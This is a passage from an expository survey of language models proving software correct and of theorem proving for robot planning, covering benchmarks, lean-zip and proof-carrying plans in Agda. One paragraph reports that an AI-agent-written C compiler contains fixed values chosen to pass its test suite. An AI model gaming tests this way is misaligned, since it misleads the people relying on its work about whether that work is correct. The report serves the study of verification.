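Experts used to need years to find the proofs for a program the size of CompCert, so few people verified software. Language models can now do much of that work. Researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks that differ in how much the model has to write: only the proof, the program and the proof, or the specification as well.

Two benchmarks from 2025 became standard. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 programming problems in Lean. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding*. For each specification, a model has to write both the program and the proof, a task they named "vericoding". The models of the time solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Verus (a verifier for Rust) and Dafny pass verification conditions to an automatic solver, whereas Lean requires an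 explicit proof.

Scores rose steeply in 2026. In the table below, both VERINA figures and the later *AlgoVeri* figure come from Eureka. *AlgoVeri* is a set of 77 classical algorithms, and its creators reported the earlier figure. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited *CLEVER*, a Lean benchmark from 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) covers part of the vericoding benchmark, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers competition problems in Rust.

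| Benchmark | What the AI writes | Earlier result | Later 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | 84.7% (2025) | 188 of 189 proved, 1 refuted |
| AlgoVeri, in Lean | Program and proof | 7.8% | 77 of 77 |
| Vericoding, in Lean | Program and proof | 27% (2025) | 95.0% of 423 selected tasks |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proof | 1 of 161 (2025) | 59 of 161 |
| VeriContest | Proof | 13.95%, in Verus | 1,007 of 1,007, in Lean |

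Eureka runs on an open-weight model with no special training for proofs, and the AlgoVeri tasks cost an average of nine cents each. The one VERINA theorem Eureka refuted was false because its statement lacked a necessary precondition.

Better models account for only part of the improvement. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the 423 vericoding tasks in the original set-up, where it could not reason before answering or search Lean's library. When it could do both and had a continuous record of its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% after ten calls to the model and 95.0% after fifty.

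The VeriContest figures are even less comparable. GPT-5.5 solved 13.95% of the problems in Verus with a single attempt at each. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to 40 official checks and three hours for each theorem. It proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792, and most of the proofs passed at the first official check. These are separate theorems about existing programs, so they apply to the Rust originals only if the translation is accurate. To test the translation, the researchers ran 105 of the Lean programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the Rust original.

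The score of 59 on CLEVER looks low mostly because of errors in the benchmark. A model must turn an English description into a specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by people. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 15 cases the reference had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P then Q". Two other tasks could be completed only by settling open conjectures in mathematics. The best system proved its program correct against the reference in 72 of the 78 tasks without such faults.

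Proving a program correct often failed to reveal these errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced verified programs for 34 of the faulty specifications. Bursuc and colleagues likewise found a few specifications in their own benchmark that trivial programs could satisfy, much as the empty list satisfies "returns a sorted list". A verified program can also be too slow. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When the researchers compiled these programs to Python and ran the competition's tests, 44 exceeded the time limit and only 6 passed.

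Larger, messier code is still harder to verify. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) present EasyProver in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. It settled every VERINA task by proof or refutation. They then generated new statements about Rust programs translated into Lean, whose proofs must handle details such as integer overflow. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. The generator is designed to include some false statements, so even a perfect prover might not prove all 2,000.

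In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could write and verify whole software repositories. Their benchmark has 43 repositories, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 repositories, and there were ten that no agent could complete, even when the researchers supplied the code. The agents tended to prove specifications one at a time instead of building reusable lemmas, and when they rewrote a function to make one proof easier, they sometimes broke others. Separate proofs inside existing repositories are easier. According to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a sample of such proofs.

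### lean-zip and the case for verified software

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI-written software should come with proofs, because AI produces code faster than people can review it. De Moura considers testing insufficient because a system that optimises for passing tests may pass them without being correct. One example is a C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks, which contains fixed values chosen to satisfy its test suite. A proof covers every input, and de Moura argues that the effort it requires, once the main objection, is falling quickly. Engineers would then spend more of their time on specifications. Where a specification is hard to write, they could use a slow program that is obviously correct and have the AI prove that a fast version always gives the same results.

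De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" holds only when the specification is fixed and adequate. A model that also writes the specification, or receives a weak one, can produce a valid proof that establishes very little, as happened with many of CLEVER's tasks.

The main evidence in the essay is lean-zip, an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Claude, without special training for proofs, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. It first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved, for every compression level, that

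decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

if the data is smaller than 1024³ bytes, or about one gigabyte. The limit comes from a step counter that Claude used in the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have avoided it. The last stage, still under way when de Moura wrote, was to make a faster version and prove it equivalent to the first.

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation without compressing anything. The zlib tests are therefore also needed to show that lean-zip reads and writes the zlib format. In a doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) addressed this more formally by writing the standard for Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses, in Rocq. Senjak also proved that decompression reverses compression, but struggled with the program's memory use and running time.

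AI agents have since made lean-zip much faster, with Lean rechecking the proof after every change. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that lean-zip compressed a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. The proof let the agents try risky optimisations without a person inspecting each one, since any change that broke the round trip would fail the check. Outside testers found two bugs, both in places the proofs do not cover (jmason.ie, 2026).

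De Moura concludes that the main obstacle to verified software is now the quality of proof assistants and their libraries, rather than the ability of AI. Vero's results, published six months later, are evidence against this for large programs, because the agents had Lean's tools and still failed on 16 of the 43 repositories. De Moura concedes that zlib is an easy case, with a clear written standard and no concurrency. Lean FRO (2026) describes a harder case that is in progress. Signal Shot, a joint project with the makers of the messaging app Signal, aims to verify the app's encryption protocol and the Rust code that implements it.

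## How does finding a plan become finding a proof?

A constructive proof that a plan exists has to supply the plan, so a theorem prover can serve as a planner. Researchers first treated the plan as an object whose existence has to be proved, and later found a logic in which the proof itself is the plan.

### Reading a plan off a proof

*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) described how QA3, a general theorem prover, could plan for a robot. Green used the situation calculus, a notation John McCarthy had introduced a few years earlier. In this notation, every fact includes the state in which it holds, and an action is a function from one state to the next. For example, push(box, b, c, s) is the state that results from pushing the box from b to c in state s.

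Green's first example has three axioms. The second and third hold for every state s:

A1. at(box, b, s₁)
A2. at(box, b, s) → at(box, c, push(box, b, c, s))
A3. at(box, c, s) → at(box, d, push(box, c, d, s))

The goal is to get the box to d, so the theorem is "there exists a state s such that at(box, d, s)". QA3 argues by contradiction. It assumes that the box is at d in no state, and works backwards through the axioms until the assumption conflicts with A1. To keep track of the plan, Green attached an "answer" to the assumption, and each axiom fills in more of it:

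| Axiom used | Still to be shown | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| none | at(box, d, s) | s |
| A3 | at(box, c, s) | push(box, c, d, s) |
| A2 | at(box, b, s) | push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s)) |
| A1 | nothing | push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s₁)) |

The final answer, read from the inside out, is to push the box from b to c and then from c to d. Green had also proved that the answers are correct whatever order the prover works in.

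### Stating what stays the same

The box example is easy because only one fact matters, the position of the box. In the two-block problem, the robot can put a on b only if b is clear after it has picked up a. The prover knows that b was clear in s₀, but nothing in the logic rules out that picking up a has put something on b. Someone has to add an axiom such as

clear(y, s) → clear(y, pickUp(x, s)).

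A statement like this, that an action leaves a fact unchanged, is called a frame axiom. With two blocks, there are nine possible facts: the hand can be empty, and each block can be in the hand, on the table, clear, or on the other block. The robot can pick up either block or put either one on the other, so there are four actions and 36 pairs of a fact and an action. Each pick-up changes three facts and each put-down changes four, so the action changes the fact in 14 pairs. The other 22 need frame axioms.

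With n blocks there are (n + 1)² facts and n² actions, and the number of unchanged pairs is

n²(n + 1)² − (4n² − n).

For ten blocks this is 11,710, compared with 100 axioms for what the actions do. A few of these pairs never matter, such as b staying in the hand while the robot picks up a. With variables, six frame axioms are enough for any number of blocks. But after each action, the prover still has to apply them separately to each fact it needs.

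Green met the problem in an example where a robot goes to b and asks for directions to c. The axiom for asking must also state that the robot is still at b afterwards. Green warned that if a solution depends on many such conditions, the prover will take a long time to find it.

STRIPS assumed that facts not mentioned in an action's effects stay true. In *How to Clear a Block*, Manna and Waldinger (1986) instead kept planning by theorem proving and built the frame axioms into the prover's main inference rule.

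### A valid proof without a usable plan

Suppose a robot has to get from a to d. Action i takes it from a to either b or c, and the planner can't tell which. From b, action j leads to d, and from c, action k does. Green gave QA3 these facts and asked whether the robot could reach d. The answer was yes, with

j(i(s₀)) or k(i(s₀)).

This is correct, since one of the two sequences will work, but the robot can't act on it without knowing which one. Like the classical proof about √2^√2, the proof shows that a solution exists without identifying which candidate it is. Here the gap comes from the axiom for i, by which the robot will be at b or c, and not from excluded middle. After performing i, the robot needs its sensors to determine where it is.

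Green's repair was to add a test to the plan. The function atf(s) returns the robot's location in s, and select(x, y, z, w) returns z if x = y and w otherwise. The answer then becomes

select(atf(i(s₀)), b, j(i(s₀)), k(i(s₀))),

which means "do i, then do j if you are at b, and otherwise do k". QA3 could still have returned the ambiguous answer, so Green had to tell it to reject any step that left two different answers. Green also pointed out that the ambiguous proof already shows what to test. The two answers come from a step that separates the case where the robot is at b from the case where it is not, so the plan should branch on that condition. Case analysis in a proof corresponds to a branch in the plan, just as the even and odd cases of the halving proof became branches of a program.

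The robot also has to be able to perform the test. Suppose a robot knows that one of two doors leads to the goal, but not which one. A prover could produce the plan "if going through door 1 would reach the goal, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2". In the situation calculus, the condition is an ordinary formula about the state go(door1, s₀), and the plan provably works. But to follow the plan, the robot would need to know the result of an action before choosing whether to take it.

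One remedy is to keep states out of plans. Manna and Waldinger did this in a logic they called plan theory, which treats plans as objects in their own right. Because a plan never mentions a state, any test in it applies to the state the robot is in when it reaches the test, so the condition about door 1 can't be written. In Green's similar version, the plan for reaching d is "i, then select(atf, b, j, k)". The modeller must still limit the tests to things the robot can observe. A robot without a location sensor could not execute Green's plan either.

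### Induction and plans of any length

Branches are not enough when the number of actions is unknown. To clear a block at the bottom of a tower, a robot has to remove every block above it, however many there are. The plan that Manna and Waldinger derived from a proof by induction works roughly like this:

```
makeClear(x) = if x is clear, do nothing
               otherwise, let y be the block on x:
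                   makeClear(y)
                   move y to the table
```

If c is on b and b is on a, makeClear(a) calls makeClear(b), which calls makeClear(c). Since c is already clear, the last call does nothing. The robot then moves c to the table, followed by b.

The induction follows the relation "above", and the plan stops because each call concerns a higher block and the tower has a top. The existence of a top is an assumption about the initial state. If a problem file listed both on(a, b) and on(b, a), the plan would keep calling itself forever. Forth and Waldinger (2009), in *Deductive Formation of Recursive Workflows*, contrast ordinary software verification, where the induction can follow a predefined data structure such as a list, with planning, where the planner has to find a suitable order among physical objects.

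The proof is harder than it looks from the plan. The induction hypothesis guarantees that the robot can clear y, but not that y will still be on x afterwards, or that the robot won't have put another block on x. One solution is to prove the stronger claim that the robot can clear any block by moving only blocks above it, and only to the table. The induction then works, because clearing y leaves y where it was and puts nothing on x.

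Magnusson and Doherty (2008), in *Deductive Planning with Inductive Loops*, use an arithmetic example to illustrate the difficulty. The sum of the first x odd numbers is always a perfect square. If we assume only that the sum for some x is a square, y², then the next sum is y² + 2x + 1, and we can't infer that this is also a square. But if we try to prove that the sum is exactly x², we can assume this for x, and the next sum is x² + 2x + 1 = (x + 1)², which completes the induction step. The stronger theorem is easier to prove by induction because it gives us a stronger induction hypothesis.

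Manna and Waldinger did not say how a program could find such strengthenings. Magnusson and Doherty automated this for one type of problem, in which a drone has to film three locations so that no footage is ever more than 15 minutes old. Assuming only that each location gets a visit in every 900-second period is too weak, because the last visit may have been 899 seconds ago, which leaves the drone one second to get back. Their prover instead tries to prove that the drone can keep to a regular schedule, and that one schedule can serve all three locations. The base case of the induction supplies the actions that set up the task, and the induction step supplies the actions to repeat. Because the plan is meant to run indefinitely, the proof has to show that every round keeps the footage recent, rather than that the plan ends.

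### Facts as resources

Jean-Yves Girard introduced linear logic in 1987. In linear logic, using A to derive B consumes A, whereas in ordinary logic A remains available. Consuming facts this way suits planning, where a robot that has picked up a block no longer has an empty hand.

| Formula | Meaning in a planning problem |
|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | both A and B, as separate resources |
| A ⊸ B | an action that uses up A and produces B |
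| A ⊕ B | either A or B, and the robot does not choose which |
| !A | as many copies of A as the proof needs |
| ⊤ | whatever is left over |

Chrpa, Surynek and Vyskočil (2009), in *Encoding of Planning Problems and Their Optimizations in Linear Logic*, give a translation for STRIPS-style problems. An action's preconditions go on the left of ⊸. Its added facts go on the right, together with any preconditions that it does not remove. For the two blocks, this gives

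pick up a: handEmpty ⊗ onTable(a) ⊗ clear(a) ⊸ holding(a) ⊗ clear(a)
put a on b: holding(a) ⊗ clear(b) ⊸ on(a, b) ⊗ handEmpty

Each action also gets a "!", since nobody knows in advance how often the plan will use it. The planning problem is then to prove that the initial facts and the actions yield on(a, b) ⊗ ⊤. The ⊤ is needed because the final state contains facts besides the goal.

The rule for using an action is

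```
Γ ⊢ A        B, Δ ⊢ G
─────────────────────
  Γ, Δ, A ⊸ B ⊢ G
```

The symbol ⊢ means that the resources on its left can produce what is on its right. Applying the rule divides the current facts into two groups, Γ and Δ. If Γ provides exactly what the action needs, the action replaces Γ with B, and the remaining task is to reach the goal G from B and Δ.

To pick up a in s₀, let Γ be handEmpty, onTable(a) and clear(a), and let Δ be onTable(b) and clear(b). Γ supplies the left side of the action, so what remains to be proved is

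holding(a), clear(a), onTable(b), clear(b) ⊢ on(a, b) ⊗ ⊤.

These are the facts of s₁. The rule copied the two facts in Δ across, so b stays clear without an axiom stating it. A second use of the rule consumes holding(a) and clear(b) and gives on(a, b) and handEmpty. The fact on(a, b) meets the goal, and ⊤ absorbs the rest. Reading the uses of the rule in order gives the plan "pick up a, put a on b". With ten blocks, the method needs no frame axioms, whereas the situation calculus needed 11,710 without variables. The "frame rule" in the logic of Hill and colleagues has the same purpose.

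Ordinary logic would not work here because it allows a proof to use an assumption twice. A proof could use handEmpty once for picking up a and again for picking up b, so the robot would end up holding both. In *Generating Plans in Linear Logic* (1993), Masseron, Tollu and Vauzeilles remove the rules of classical logic that cause such problems, and prove that the remaining proofs correspond to sequences of actions. Wolfgang Bibel had proposed a similar restriction in 1986, allowing a proof to use each fact only once. Bertram Fronhofer presents that approach, the Linear Connection Method, as a way to avoid logic's traditional shortcomings in planning.

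Linear logic can also handle Green's uncertain action, which becomes at(a) ⊸ at(b) ⊕ at(c). A proof that starts from at(b) ⊕ at(c) must contain one proof for b and another for c. Because the proof is the plan, the plan has both branches, with j in one and k in the other, and the robot follows the branch for its actual location. In *Deductive synthesis of recursive plans in linear logic*, Cresswell, Smaill and Richardson add an induction rule, so one proof can give a recursive plan for problems of any size. One of their examples turns a tower of blocks upside down, and according to Magnusson and Doherty it too needed a stronger induction hypothesis. Cresswell's thesis of the same title describes a system that searches for such proofs and extracts the plans, but its search does not choose the induction rule.

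The simple translation is not accurate for every domain. Chrpa and colleagues require each action to remove only facts that are among its preconditions and to add only facts that are not already true. If "switch on the lamp" adds the fact lampOn and the robot does it twice, the state contains two copies of lampOn. Switching the lamp off removes only one, so the state still says the lamp is on. The translation also fails for an action that closes a door whether or not it is open, because it would require the door to be open first. Chrpa and colleagues fix both problems by giving each fact a twin that represents its absence and having the action consume whichever of the two is present. The twins can also express preconditions that require a fact to be false. Without them, a correct linear proof can describe a plan that fails under the original STRIPS rules.

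### Finding the plan is still hard

Green's results with the Tower of Hanoi show how much QA3's success depended on how people wrote the axioms. The puzzle is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. With a good set of 13 axioms for three discs, QA3 generated 98 intermediate statements, kept 25 of them, and found the seven-move solution easily. With many other versions people tried, it found no solution. Four discs could be much harder.

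Green also mentions a way to "cheat" by leaving out the requirement that each move end in a legal stack. QA3 would still consider only legal states, because it worked backwards from a legal final one. But the axioms would be wrong, and anyone who used them to check a plan from another source could accept an illegal move.

Finding a plan is hard whichever logic is used. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. A problem with n facts can have 2ⁿ states, and its plan may be very long. The Tower of Hanoi with d discs takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs, and a linear logic proof that applies one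 rule per move is at least as long. A recursive plan for the puzzle fits in a few lines. Green noted that an induction axiom would make it possible to derive one, but he had not run this on QA3.

No general procedure can decide what is provable in linear logic, even in a simple fragment, so using it for planning could have made matters worse. But in *The Classical AI Planning Problems in the Mirror of Horn Linear Logic* (2001), Kanovich and Vauzeilles prove that for a broad class of robot planning problems, planning with deterministic actions stays within PSPACE. If actions in these problems can have several possible outcomes, planning is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case.

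In practice, a translation helps when fast software exists for the target language. Chrpa and colleagues reported in 2009 that existing linear logic provers were almost too slow to use for planning. By contrast, SATPLAN won the optimal track of two successive International Planning Competitions by translating planning problems into propositional logic. It builds a formula that can be true only if a plan of some fixed length exists, then runs a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. SAT solvers had become very fast because many other fields needed them too.

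Most planners search through states directly, guided by estimates of how far each state is from the goal. Green already left some of the search to specialised programs. For the SRI robot, FORTRAN routines found a path around obstacles, and an axiom specified that the robot would be at the end of the path after following it. QA3 did not check the path, so an error in the routines could have led to a false theorem.

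A proof assistant can avoid this kind of trust by checking whatever the search produces. Lucas Dixon and colleagues formalised linear logic in Isabelle and wrote planning algorithms as search strategies inside it, so a badly designed strategy might fail to find a plan but could not get an invalid one accepted. A separate planner can also do the search. Once it returns a sequence of actions, the prover no longer has to choose which action to apply next, and the linear logic proof needs only one use of the ⊸ rule for each action, plus some routine bookkeeping.

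## How does a proof assistant check a plan?

A proof assistant can check a planner's plan much as a compiler checks the types in a program. Schwaab and colleagues built a system in Agda that does this in 2019. It represents a planning problem as a type, P ⇝ Q, where P describes the initial state and Q describes the goal. A plan has this type if it leads from P to Q. For the two blocks, Agda accepts "pick up a, put a on b" as having the right type but rejects "put a on b, pick up a".

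It might seem simpler to use Agda's own function type and accept any function that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. But such a function could be an arbitrary proof that has nothing to do with the robot's actions. Schwaab and colleagues therefore defined a small language of plans with its own typing rules. A plan in this language is a list of actions that ends with "halt", and

Γ ⊢ f : P ⇝ Q

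means that the plan f has the type P ⇝ Q in the domain model Γ, which lists the preconditions and effects of every action.

The Curry-Howard correspondence applies twice here. The plan f is a program whose type is the planning problem, P ⇝ Q. The derivation showing that f has this type is also a term in Agda, and its type is the whole statement Γ ⊢ f : P ⇝ Q. Agda checks this derivation as the proof object.

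### States as types

A state in this system is a list of facts, each marked + for true or − for false. For example, {handEmpty⁺, onTable(a)⁻} means that the hand is empty and a is not on the table. It doesn't specify where b is. A "world" is a complete list of the true facts, so any fact missing from it is false. A world satisfies a state if it contains every fact marked + and no fact marked −, so many worlds can satisfy the same state.

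Picking up a requires handEmpty⁺, onTable(a)⁺ and clear(a)⁺. It shouldn't matter if the current state also lists two facts about b. Subtyping takes care of this. If the state S contains every signed fact in the state T, then S is a subtype of T, or S <: T for short. Every world that satisfies S also satisfies T, so S will do wherever an action requires T. (The 2019 paper writes the symbol the other way round; the notation here follows the 2020 paper.)

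The override operator, ⊔, computes the next state. S ⊔ E starts from S and goes through the signed facts in E. For each one, it deletes any existing entry for that fact and adds the new one:

{handEmpty⁺, onTable(a)⁺, onTable(b)⁺} ⊔ {handEmpty⁻, onTable(a)⁻, holding(a)⁺}
= {handEmpty⁻, onTable(a)⁻, onTable(b)⁺, holding(a)⁺}

Block b stays on the table because E doesn't mention it, which is the STRIPS assumption again.

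Two rules are enough to type any plan:

```
     S <: Q
────────────────  Halt
Γ ⊢ halt : S ⇝ Q

S <: P     (α : P ⇝ E) ∈ Γ     Γ ⊢ f : S ⊔ E ⇝ Q
────────────────────────────────────────────────  Seq
               Γ ⊢ α; f : S ⇝ Q
```

By the Halt rule, a plan may stop in S if S contains everything the goal requires. By the Seq rule, a plan may begin with the action α if S contains α's preconditions P, and if the rest of the plan leads from S ⊔ E to the goal. The two-block plan uses Seq twice and Halt once:

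| Rule | Facts it requires | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | handEmpty⁺, onTable(a)⁺, onTable(b)⁺, clear(a)⁺, clear(b)⁺ |
| Seq, pick up a | handEmpty⁺, onTable(a)⁺, clear(a)⁺ | handEmpty⁻, onTable(a)⁻, holding(a)⁺, onTable(b)⁺, clear(a)⁺, clear(b)⁺ |
| Seq, put a on b | holding(a)⁺, clear(b)⁺ | handEmpty⁺, onTable(a)⁻, holding(a)⁻, on(a, b)⁺, onTable(b)⁺, clear(a)⁺, clear(b)⁻ |
| Halt | on(a, b)⁺ | unchanged |

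Most of the proof object consists of directions for finding each required fact in the current list. For instance, "there, there, here" points to the third entry. Schwaab and colleagues print the full proof object for a four-action plan that builds a tower of three blocks, and it fills more than a page. If the plan started with "put a on b", the proof object would have to point to holding(a)⁺ in the initial state. That fact isn't in the list, so nobody can write the proof object.

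### The five rules of the PCP logic

In 2020, Hill and colleagues replaced these two rules with the Proof-Carrying Plans (PCP) logic, which draws on Hoare logic and separation logic. Hoare logic, from 1969, is a system for proving that a program leads from a precondition to a postcondition. Separation logic extends it to programs that change a computer's memory, and lets a proof deal with one piece of memory and ignore the rest.

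The PCP logic likewise gives each action a type that mentions only the facts it involves:

pick up a : {handEmpty⁺, onTable(a)⁺, clear(a)⁺} ⇝ {handEmpty⁻, onTable(a)⁻, holding(a)⁺, clear(a)⁺}

The right-hand side describes the state after the action, so it includes `clear(a)⁺`, which a PDDL effect list would omit because picking up `a` doesn't change it. Hill and colleagues first translated effect lists word for word, and their system rejected many good plans because the translation had dropped such facts. Their translation program now copies them to the right-hand side.

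| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| ApplyAction | Take an action from the domain model, fill in its variables, and check constraints such as x ≠ y |
| Frame | Add one signed fact to both sides of a single action's type, if neither side mentions that fact |
| Composition | Join a plan from P to Q with a plan from Q′ to R, if Q <: Q′ |
| Weakening | Add facts to the precondition, or reorder it |
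| Shrink | Drop facts from the postcondition, or reorder it |

Hill and colleagues' goal for the two blocks is {on(a, b)⁺, onTable(b)⁺}, so b has to stay on the table. Their derivation goes as follows:

1. ApplyAction gives the type of "pick up a" shown above.
2. Two uses of Frame add clear(b)⁺ and onTable(b)⁺ to both sides. The postcondition is now {handEmpty⁻, onTable(a)⁻, holding(a)⁺, clear(a)⁺, clear(b)⁺, onTable(b)⁺}.
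3. ApplyAction checks that a and b are different blocks and gives "put a on b" the type {holding(a)⁺, clear(b)⁺} ⇝ {holding(a)⁻, clear(b)⁻, on(a, b)⁺, handEmpty⁺}.
4. Three uses of Frame add clear(a)⁺, onTable(b)⁺ and onTable(a)⁻ to both sides of that type.
5. Composition joins the two actions. The postcondition from step 2 contains the whole precondition from step 4, and also handEmpty⁻, which Composition drops. Frame could not have carried handEmpty⁻ past the second action, because that action's postcondition already mentions handEmpty.
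6. Shrink reduces the final state to the two facts in the goal.
7. Weakening puts the facts of the initial state in the order in which the problem lists them.

That makes ten rule applications for two actions, and half of them are uses of Frame.

Frame works only on single actions. Hill and colleagues explain why with two made-up actions:

α : {clear(a)⁺} ⇝ {clear(a)⁻, clear(b)⁺}
α′ : {clear(a)⁻} ⇝ {clear(a)⁺}

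Composition can join them, since α's postcondition contains clear(a)⁻. The combined plan has the type {clear(a)⁺} ⇝ {clear(a)⁺}, in which clear(b) no longer appears. If Frame worked on whole plans, it could now add clear(b)⁻ to both sides:

α; α′ : {clear(a)⁺, clear(b)⁻} ⇝ {clear(a)⁺, clear(b)⁻}

This is false, because α makes b clear and α′ leaves it clear. With the restriction, Frame cannot carry clear(b)⁻ through the plan, because it would first have to carry it past α, whose postcondition mentions clear(b).

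Separation logic doesn't need this restriction because its programs may touch only memory that their preconditions mention or that they have newly allocated. A planning action, however, can change facts that its precondition doesn't mention. For example, "put a on b" makes handEmpty true. Hill and colleagues point out that Frame could also work on whole plans if it checked every state in the derivation for the added fact.

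### The well-formed handler

A typed plan is still only a list of names. To run it, Hill and colleagues use an action handler, a function that takes an action and a world and returns a new world. Running a plan means calling the handler on each action in turn. They prove this soundness theorem in Agda:

*If Γ ⊢ {P} ⇝ {Q} | f, then for every world w that satisfies P and every well-formed handler δ, running f on w with δ gives a world that satisfies Q.*

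The bar before f separates the plan from its type. The theorem covers every world that satisfies P, so it holds whether the facts P leaves out are true or false. If on(a, b) is the only goal, the two-block plan also has a derivation from an initial state without onTable(b)⁺, so it also works when b is on a third block.

A handler δ is well-formed if the following holds for every action α. Suppose that a world w satisfies a state S, that S contains α's preconditions, and that α's constraints hold. Then the world that δ returns must satisfy S ⊔ E, where E is α's postcondition. Since S can be a complete description of w, the handler must make exactly the changes that the domain model lists.

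The proof is by induction on the derivation. For ApplyAction, the condition on the handler gives the result directly. Composition runs one plan after the other, and Weakening and Shrink hold because a world that satisfies a state also satisfies any smaller state. The Frame case uses the other half of the condition, that the handler changes nothing else. Without it, a fact that Frame carried past an action might no longer be true.

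Schwaab and colleagues supply a "canonical" handler that meets the condition. It goes through an action's effects, adding the positive facts to a list and removing the negative ones. It is well-formed as long as no state lists a fact as both positive and negative. The handler only updates this list and does not move any actual blocks.

If the program sends "pick up a" to a real gripper, the gripper, its motors and its software become part of the handler, and the theorem applies only if they are well-formed too. The condition fails if the gripper doesn't lift a, because onTable(a) stays true, or if the arm picks up a but knocks b off the table. The handler must also be a function, so the same action in the same world must always have the same result. A gripper that drops one block in fifty doesn't meet this requirement unless the world includes whatever makes it slip. Agda can't prove any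 of this about hardware, so engineers have to establish it by testing.

### Facts with both signs

Schwaab and colleagues' system assumes that states are consistent. To show what happens when one is not, they define an action called "naughty" that has no preconditions and makes handEmpty both true and false. The system accepts this one action as a plan for the goal "handEmpty and not handEmpty". No world satisfies that goal, so no handler can be well-formed for this domain, and the soundness theorem is only vacuously true. If the Agda code also assumes that every state is consistent, the naughty action contradicts that assumption, and Agda accepts a value of the empty type, from which anything can be proved.

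The rules of the PCP logic accept only states in which each fact appears once. So they reject the car's trip from the museum to the museum, because its postcondition would contain both isAt(car, museum)⁻ and isAt(car, museum)⁺. Agda reports a type error at that action. In some planners the same trip leaves the car at the museum, and in others it doesn't.

### How long the check takes

Writing derivations by hand would be tedious, so Hill and colleagues wrote a Lisp program that translates a PDDL domain, problem and plan into Agda and generates the derivation. If the program generates a bad derivation, Agda rejects it. A mistake in translating the domain is more serious, because Agda could then accept a correct proof about the wrong actions.

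They tested the system on four standard domains, using a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory:

| Domain | Time for Agda to check the proof (s) | Time to generate it (s) | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10.3 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Satellite | 15.7 | 0.03 | 9 |
| Logistics | 28.9 | 0.07 | 24 |
| Mprime | 42.0 | 0.09 | 11 |

These times are long for such short plans, and most of the proof steps are uses of Frame. The Logistics proof has 887 rule applications: 838 of Frame, 24 of ApplyAction, 23 of Composition, one of Weakening and one of Shrink. The Mprime proof is almost exactly as long, with 865 uses of Frame, although the plan has fewer than half as many actions. The Mprime states contain more facts, which probably also explains why Agda takes longer to check the proof.

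The Lisp program carries every fact in the current world past every action, whether or not anything later requires it. Even in the two-block derivation, two of the five uses of Frame are unnecessary. The goal requires onTable(b)⁺ and the second action requires clear(b)⁺, but nothing requires clear(a)⁺ or onTable(a)⁻ once the robot has put a down.

Hill and colleagues believe that the times reflect this inefficiency rather than a limit of the approach, and that without the redundant steps the proof grows in proportion to the plan. For some plans, it probably grows faster than that. If the first of 24 actions establishes a fact that the goal requires, the proof has to use Frame to carry that fact past the other 23, and a goal with many such facts needs many such steps. The 2019 rules avoid these steps because the override operator carries all the facts at once. With those rules, the proof for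 the Logistics plan would need 24 uses of Seq and one of Halt.

### Running plans with extra checks

Agda can compile its programs to Haskell or to executable files. Hill and colleagues did this for the Blocksworld, Logistics and Satellite examples, and each ran in 0.02 seconds. They suggest that such files could run directly on robots and carry their proofs of correctness. As with extraction in Rocq, users then have to trust the compiler as well as the proof. Since these programs only update a list of facts, someone would first have to write a handler that sends commands to the robot.

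Dependent types can put further requirements on the handler. In one example from Hill and colleagues, a robot has a fixed amount of energy and each action uses one unit. The handler then has the type

Action → World × Energy(n + 1) → World × Energy(n).

Nobody can call this handler with Energy(0), since 0 is not n + 1 for any natural number n. The handler also has to return exactly one unit less than it received, or it will not compile.

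Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues developed this idea into a general method in *Actions You Can Handle* (2021). They distinguish intrinsic properties, which the planner takes into account through preconditions, from extrinsic ones, which a handler checks as the plan runs. A property might be extrinsic because PDDL can't express it, or because the planner lacks the information it needs, as when a taxi meets roadworks and uses more fuel than expected. It might also be extrinsic because plans nearly always satisfy it, so that checking it afterwards takes less computation than making the planner search with an extra constraint.

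Their example has three taxis, three passengers and a plan with three actions:

1. Taxi 3 takes passenger 3 from location 3 to location 1.
2. Taxi 1 drives empty from location 1 to location 2.
3. Taxi 3 takes passenger 1 from location 1 to location 3.

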